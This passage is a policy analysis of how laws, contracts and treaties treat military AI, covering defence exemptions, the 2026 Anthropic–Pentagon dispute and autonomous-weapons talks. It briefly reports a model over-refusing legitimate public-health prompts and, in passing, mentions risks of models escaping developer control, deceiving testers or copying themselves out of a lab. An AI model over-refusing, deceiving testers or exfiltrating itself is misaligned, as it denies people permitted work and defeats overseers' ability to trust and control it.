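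Among the governments that voted no, the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies, while the United Kingdom said it lacked consensus, according to EconoTimes. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. None of these reported objections concerned the exclusion of military AI, which both sides seem to accept.

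Support fell from consensus in 2024 to a bare plurality in 2026 while the exclusion stayed in place. This suggests that a military exemption cannot secure agreement when states distrust each other for other reasons. The exemption's defenders could still be right, since a text that covered armies might have attracted even fewer votes. These were also votes on recommendations, and a government may bargain differently over a binding treaty.

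### National laws

National legislatures have mostly followed the EU in leaving defence out, but with different wording. The most detailed survey of national rules for general-purpose models, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. It recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting, and found recurring exemptions. The survey excluded defence because governments often do not publish their military rules. This was reasonable, but it means the survey can't show whether a country that exempted defence from its civilian rules has separate military rules or none.

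The wording of five countries' laws and bills shows how much the choice of formula matters.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used only for national defence or national security and leaves it to a presidential decree to specify which systems qualify. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 with a similar exclusion for national defence. China has no single AI law. Its Data Security Law of 2021 assigns rulemaking for military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services that companies offer to the public. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, named officials whose activities it would not cover. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no defence exclusion.

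| Law or bill | Operative words, translated where necessary | What the clause leaves out | Who draws the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "solely" for national defence or national security | Systems with no civilian use | The government, by decree |
| Brazil, Senate bill of 2024 | "exclusively" for national defence | Defence systems, but not intelligence as such | Regulators and courts, from the text |
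| China, Data Security Law | rules "separately" made by the Central Military Commission | Military data, from civilian rule-making | The military leadership |
| China, generative AI measures | services "to the public" | Any internal use, military or not | Regulators, from how a provider offers the service |
| Canada, lapsed bill | "under the direction or control of" the defence minister | Everything the minister directs, whatever its purpose | The chain of command |
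| Japan, AI Promotion Act | None | Nothing | Nobody |

A software maker might sell the same program, which predicts when a vehicle will need a new part, to an army and a bus company. South Korea's law covers the program because, with a civilian use, it does not serve defence "solely". The Brazilian wording probably has the same effect, though the army could argue that its own copy serves only defence. Under the Canadian bill, the army's copy would have been exempt as soon as the defence minister controlled the activity, even if it was identical to the bus company's. The Canadian test is the broadest of the three. It is also the easiest to apply, because an official can check who is in charge without examining the software.

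The decree gives the government some control over how narrow the South Korean exemption is, although the word "solely" makes the clause look narrow. If the government published a list of exempt categories, outsiders could at least see what the law leaves out. If it describes those categories in general terms, the ministry seeking the exemption may end up deciding whether it qualifies.

China's data law, unlike the others, still requires military data to be protected. It removes civilian regulators' authority over that data but requires the Central Military Commission to make its own rules in accordance with the law. This offers little reassurance to a foreign government trying to judge Chinese restraint unless the Commission publishes the rules and someone outside the armed forces can check that units follow them.

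The Chinese measures on generative AI cover only services offered to the public, so they don't apply to an army that runs a chatbot for its own staff, or to a university or factory that does the same. This military exemption is implicit, so a search of the measures for the word "military" would miss it.

Japan's AI Act has no military exclusion, but this makes little difference because the Act mostly sets out principles and a government plan for promoting AI. It imposes no testing requirement from which a defence ministry would need an exemption.

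The survey by Schwab and colleagues suggests that a military exemption removes little protection today in most of the twenty jurisdictions it covers. Only 22% of the provisions it recorded are in binding law. Sixteen of the jurisdictions address at least three of the survey's four areas, but outside the EU none of them legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models in these countries have the power to act on what they find. An exemption could matter more if a legislature later strengthens the duties without removing it.

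The sample also leaves out the United States and China, which build the most powerful models. An exemption in either country therefore affects the systems that other governments have most reason to fear.

### Federal rules in the United States

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. The federal government regulates its own use of AI through memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The current memorandum, M-25-21, dates from April 2025 and requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and ensure that people can intervene. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver.

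These requirements do not apply to AI that is part of a "national security system". Federal law defines that term by a system's function, whether the system is an agency's or a contractor's. It includes computer systems for intelligence work, command and control of forces, and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also includes systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, except routine administrative ones such as payroll and personnel management.

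The OMB rules therefore cover only some of the Defense Department's uses of AI. The department should test AI that sorts applications for civilian jobs, as any other department would, but the memorandum doesn't apply to AI that tracks incoming missiles. The public has little means of checking which uses the department treats as exempt, because M-25-21 also excuses it from the yearly inventory in which other agencies list their uses of AI.

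President Biden's administration wrote separate rules for the excluded systems. His National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024 came with a framework that banned some uses. Agencies could not use AI to remove human control from the steps needed to inform and carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, or to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. For other high-impact uses, the framework required risk assessments, realistic testing and operator training. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements, for example if they would unacceptably impede a critical operation.

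As written, the framework was close to the civilian rules and in places stricter, so systems exempt from the OMB rules were still regulated. However, no independent body enforced the framework, and a president could cancel it without Congress's approval.

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and told officials to review all agency actions under it. He gave OMB sixty days to revise its civilian memoranda, which led to M-25-21. His order set no deadline for revising the national security framework and neither withdrew nor confirmed it. A Defense Department official could reasonably have wondered whether the framework's bans still applied, and a rival government had even less reason to rely on them.

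### State laws and the White House accord

California and New York have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier developers, but neither state can regulate the Defense Department. Their laws therefore exclude the department even without a written military exemption. Federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution, and the Supreme Court has held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819 that states may not control the federal government's operations.

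States may generally apply their ordinary laws to federal contractors, including companies that build AI models for the Pentagon, as long as those laws don't single contractors out or obstruct federal work. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state workers' compensation law because it treated federal contractors at a nuclear site worse than other employers. A law that applies to every frontier developer should avoid that problem.

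California's SB 53 has no exclusion for models with a military purpose. According to Schwab and colleagues, the law covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". A large company that trains a model above that threshold only for the Defense Department therefore starts out with the same duties as a developer of consumer chatbots. It must publish a safety framework and, when it makes the model available to a customer, release a report on the model.

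Three provisions limit those duties. The company may redact its publications to protect national security. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so the company need not assess what happens when the army uses the model as intended. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the contract forbids the company to disclose that the model exists, for example, California can't require a public report on it.

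The exemption in SB 53 is much narrower than the EU's. The company must still plan for risks that do not come from the government's own use, such as theft of the model or the model escaping its developer's control. These may be among the most serious dangers of a military model. The word "lawful" also leaves room to argue that the exemption does not cover illegal government uses.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its duties on frontier developers. Like California's law, it cannot constitutionally bind the Defense Department. A contractor that trains its own frontier model would have to comply unless federal law or the needs of the contract prevented it. How a court would resolve such a conflict is uncertain, and the Pentagon could avoid the question by including secrecy terms in the contract from the start.

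President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, in which the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it places no legal obligation on the Defense Department or its suppliers. An auditor might still look at how a company develops a model that it later sells to the military. Once the work is classified, though, the auditor needs a security clearance, and the government that buys the model decides who gets one.

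## Military use of AI under company policies and defence contracts

Where the law exempts military AI, the supplier's terms of use may be the only written limit on how a military uses a commercial model. Leading American AI companies have loosened their terms since 2024. In 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, drop its last two limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the department blacklisted it. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

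### How a supplier's terms work

Customers of an AI company accept its usage policy as part of their contract. Armed forces often buy through a contractor instead. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, for example, that Claude reached American commanders through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for military decisions. In such cases the policy binds the contractor, and it binds the armed forces only if their agreement with the contractor includes its terms.

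The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of such terms on military networks. Anthropic delivers a copy of the model to the department or its contractor, and then cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block anything, and Anthropic never sees the scores. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer used Claude in a forbidden way, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from the department, a contractor or the press.

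The remedies are weak as well. A company that sells through a contractor usually has no contract with the government to sue under. A direct seller would still need evidence, much of it classified. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute about a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent judges from deciding such a case, they should leave both sides in the position they were in when the suit was filed. The supplier's practical remedy is to withhold the next version of the model. People harmed by a forbidden use generally can't enforce the contract because they aren't parties to it.

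A developer can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. A copy on a classified network will still refuse them, even if no one monitors its use. But this training is imprecise. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

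### Looser policies, 2024 to 2026

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both "military and warfare" uses and weapons development. The revised policy dropped the general ban on military use but still prohibited customers from using OpenAI's services to harm people or develop weapons. The change allowed OpenAI to work with the Pentagon on cybersecurity.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone video for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Its new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law. Its executives explained the change by citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Outsiders could check whether Google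 was building a weapon much more easily than they can check whether it has weighed benefits against risks properly.

Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions to it. In June 2024 it allowed selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but kept its restrictions on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the California district court found, the Defense Department's version also permitted offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds weapons development to the permitted uses. But Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His account is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that Anthropic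 had agreed to drop most restrictions and refused on only two, though he may have been describing the general policy.

### The dispute with Anthropic

At first the department had few complaints about those two limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a standard term for all the department's AI contracts.

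The department also began to doubt that it could depend on Claude. An Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might object during a war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

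On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), some senators called the government's position "incoherent and extreme" because it treated the same company as both dangerous and indispensable.

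Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

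The armed forces kept using Claude in the meantime. Hiebert cites *Wall Street Journal* and Axios reports that American forces relied on it for operations in Iran within hours of the ban.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that allows use "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI says the agreement still protects its red lines, which cover mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

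The contract's limits mostly repeat existing law. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On surveillance, it refers to the Fourth Amendment and the National Security Act of 1947, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a sentence ruling out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also says that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes to them would not loosen its limits.

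OpenAI puts more weight on its technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI argues that this makes its red lines easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. It can probably see more of how its models are used, since Anthropic had handed over a copy of its model and could see nothing. But a cloud-only rule does not limit how the army uses a model's answers. A model in a data centre could still choose coordinates for a drone to attack, or search records about Americans.

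### Two laws, two rulings

The department had used two procurement laws against Anthropic, and Anthropic (2026) had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
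| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Failed contract talks |
| Effect | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Claude stays out of the department's systems and its contractors' work for it |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage a model after delivery. The department tests each new version before using it, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but it could not punish Anthropic for its public statements.

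The law before the D.C. Circuit covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it doesn't work as the buyer needs. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

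In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises this reading as too broad, asking whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection is also a supply-chain risk. The ruling also creates a problem for suppliers, who would find it nearly impossible to enforce a purely written limit on a classified network but could be accused of manipulation if they trained the limit into the model. OpenAI's safety software seems vulnerable to the same accusation, since it can also stop a model from doing what the army asks. The department accepted that software in a contract, but a later secretary might not accept it.

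Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by late November, so the department's exclusion of Claude was still in force at the start of December 2026. Michael said on 20 November that the department was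 not using Claude for "war activities".

### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, but Anthropic's chief executive is unelected. If every supplier could add its own limits, what an army may do would depend on which companies it bought from, and another company's owners might forbid uses that both Anthropic's critics and its admirers would want. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses.

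Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for that call. However, the department says it wants neither of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local news station. If so, the two limits would have restricted the department little, though it could reply that the next company's limits might restrict it more.

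Amodei wrote that the department, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular one. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that surveillance law is out of date because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that legislators never considered. If so, a promise to obey the law would permit much of what Anthropic feared.

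Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since the government could still buy elsewhere. But the company's limits are not democratic, because Anthropic can rewrite them whenever it likes, as Google did with its own, and the public has no say. I think the government's argument is a persuasive reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's other customers should have to drop it too.

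### An exemption by contract

The department largely got what it wanted without a vote in Congress. Hegseth's strategy applies "any lawful use" to all the department's AI contracts, and OpenAI accepted equivalent wording. The terms this wording replaced were private promises, so it is not strictly an exemption from law. But "lawful" forbids little where legislators have left military AI out of their rules, so the contracts have the same gaps as public law. Congress could close these gaps by writing the two limits into a statute, which would also answer the government's complaint about unelected vendors.

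Congress gave the department its power to punish a refusal when it passed both procurement laws. The courts disagree about whether Congress meant those laws to apply to an American company that openly declines certain work.

Competition between suppliers made the demand easier to enforce. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI signed within hours of the ban. Elon Musk's xAI has also begun supplying its Grok model to the armed forces. Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, warned of a "race to the bottom" if the first company to cross an ethical line wins the contract.

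The evidence for such a race is mixed. OpenAI and Google loosened their policies before Hegseth's demand, which fits the theory. But Google also gave a political reason, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each motive counted. OpenAI asked for its own limits and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned over the Pentagon deal. The strongest pressure in 2026 came from a single large buyer that set the same term for everyone, so an agreement among suppliers to keep their limits would have had to survive that buyer's threats as well as competing bids from other suppliers.

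A company with enough civilian customers could also survive refusing the Pentagon. Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It still raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A specialist defence contractor, whose main customer is the Pentagon, could not have kept refusing in the same way.

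## The separate rules for military AI and what they leave out

Under a contract that allows "any lawful use", an army may do whatever the law does not forbid. Governments that exempt armies from AI legislation usually argue that other laws already limit what armies can do, as the EU did in Recital 24, citing international law. Nearly all of those limits concern the use of force. They cover very little about how an army trains a powerful model or what it must do if it loses control of one.

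### Humanitarian law and weapons reviews

International humanitarian law binds every party to an armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. An army that uses a model to identify targets must still take these precautions, which probably include finding out how often the model mistakes a clinic for a barracks.

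The duties are hardest to apply to autonomous weapons. Someone who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. A commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm of an attack against its expected military advantage, and can't do this well without knowing roughly where the attack will happen. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, has warned that the rules protecting civilians are harder to obey when a weapon's effects are hard to predict and limit. The American government stresses that AI could instead make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. Which of them is right about a particular weapon depends on how it performs in tests, and armies rarely publish the results.

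Armies also do most of the enforcing, by investigating and prosecuting their own members. For example, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon is investigating a strike near an Iranian naval base that hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The report does not say that AI played a part. The International Criminal Court can try war crimes, but the United States, China, Russia and Israel are not members. War crimes also generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who reasonably trusted a faulty program may not have committed one.

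Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons before using them. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice, government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. To review an AI weapon, they need error rates measured in conditions like those of the expected battlefield.

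China and Russia are parties to the protocol, but the United States is not, though the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the treaty does not require it to share the results. A review of one version of the software may also reveal little about the next version.

Article 36 barely applies to frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that ranks targets for an officer is a "means or method of warfare". A model that writes code and summarises reports almost certainly isn't one until somebody builds it into a weapon. Even then, reviewers assess whether an army could lawfully use the weapon and have no duty to check whether the underlying model deceives its testers or could copy itself out of the laboratory.

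### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Department of Defense policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

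Senior officials must approve some weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or request further instructions. Several types are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden mass of missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

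The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, although the department sometimes gives that impression. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department statement claiming that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But a commander could exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. In the same statement, the department holds the operator and the chain of command legally responsible, which is clearer than the rule about judgment.

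Outsiders can't easily check whether the department follows the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress gets somewhat more information. It already required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* added provisions on waivers and legal reviews. Legislators may therefore learn that the Pentagon skipped a review, though foreign governments probably won't.

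The directive is also due to change. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which requires the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Senator Ruben Gallego, worried about the haste, asked the department how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries manipulate autonomous weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians (Gallego, 2026). In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees a more basic problem in the disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is. He favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

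The memorandum also removed some limits by rescinding President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the framework that banned AI from removing human control over a president's nuclear decisions. This seems to settle whether the framework still applied, which had been left open in 2025. The memorandum ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, to match the civilian rules where appropriate. The defence authorisation act for 2025 still states, as American policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

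Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been planning for more autonomy. Its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack, is separate from the directive. NDTV reports that an unpublished revision of the doctrine, approved in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The revision acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not necessarily contradict the revision, since the quoted passages come from a chapter about the future.

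The directive has two large gaps. It excludes cyber capabilities. It also doesn't treat a program that recommends targets as an autonomous weapon, because an officer makes the final choice. If the program recommends several hundred targets a day, the officer may have less than a minute to review each one, and the directive sets no minimum review time.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

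In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on how armed forces should use AI and autonomous systems responsibly, and it revised the text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to decision-support tools as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their lives and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

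Nobody checks whether states follow the declaration, which is voluntary and provides for no inspections or penalties. The first version included a provision that states should keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version did not.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

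Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes the Seoul blueprint's main principles as compliance with international law and ethics, and safeguards against malfunction. The blueprint also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China objected to the blueprint, although President Xi Jinping accepted a similar statement on nuclear weapons with President Biden two months later. China's objection may therefore have been more to the forum, or to the rest of the document, than to the nuclear principle.

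The drop in 2026 may have several causes. The United States had a new administration that opposed international AI regulation, and each summit asked for somewhat more than the last. Many governments also told the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, which Afina wrote her study for, that they would rather discuss these matters within the UN. At the five regional consultations before the Spanish summit, all of which Afina attended, governments largely agreed on the importance of international law, risk reduction and work with industry, so the low number of endorsements doesn't show that they rejected the principles. But the two countries with the most advanced AI have not accepted the latest version.

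The summits have come closer than most of these bodies to discussing how armies obtain AI. Participants in Afina's consultations had to decide, in a fictional crisis, what assurances to demand from suppliers of electronic warfare tools, surveillance drone swarms and decision-support systems. They concluded that companies' design choices, data and testing decisively shape military AI. The summit documents, however, set out voluntary commitments for governments and place no duties on companies.

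### The autonomous weapons talks

Talks on a binding treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention exists to regulate weapons, so nobody can ask for a military exemption. The parties instead protect themselves by taking decisions only by consensus. A single objection can block a new rule, according to Khaama Press. The consensus rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, because the others can't outvote them on their own weapons, but it also gives each of them a veto.

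The UN General Assembly has no such rule. In October 2026 its First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with the support of 163 states. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December.

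The committee's first resolution on the subject, in 2023, received 164 votes in favor, with 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted no, while China and Israel abstained. That text was much less demanding and mainly asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views. Support has stayed almost level as the resolutions have become more demanding. But a government can vote for treaty talks in the Assembly without accepting any limit on its weapons.

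Before the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November, a group of government experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. At the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations. According to Khaama Press, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

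Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. They could recommend a binding protocol, but the parties would then have to adopt it by consensus.

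The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty is still possible. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted one finished by the end of 2026, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down".

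This outcome supports one claim by defenders of military exemptions, that major powers resist binding limits on their own forces. It also shows that those powers will keep discussing such limits, at least where they have a veto. It is unclear which limits they would accept. China, for example, proposed in 2022 to ban only weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would place almost no limits on them.

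Even the treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants would cover only part of military AI. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict other autonomous weapons. It could change how armies attack, and perhaps how engineers design weapons. But it would not cover AI models that plan military campaigns or break into computer networks, unless those models also select and attack targets.

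### The Trump–Xi understanding and the incident channel

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The understanding is known from Bessent's account, and his wording varied. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker because it would allow a general to approve an invasion and let autonomous drones choose every target in it.

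Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that the two leaders and President Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump and Xi could have published a sentence on AI as well. Perhaps they disagreed about the wording, or wanted to avoid a commitment that others could hold them to.

The earlier agreement between Biden and Xi was firmer. In November 2024 they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting, as Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reported. But the statement covers only that decision, not the warning systems that inform it. A president could order a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and still comply with the statement.

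Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the contest for AI supremacy. The US had tightened its chip restrictions on China three days before the leaders met.

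The two governments are also planning a channel for AI incidents, which the White House announced after a summit in September. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In a separate VOA report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in the same report a lower threshold that would include an AI agent getting into a computer system in the other country without permission.

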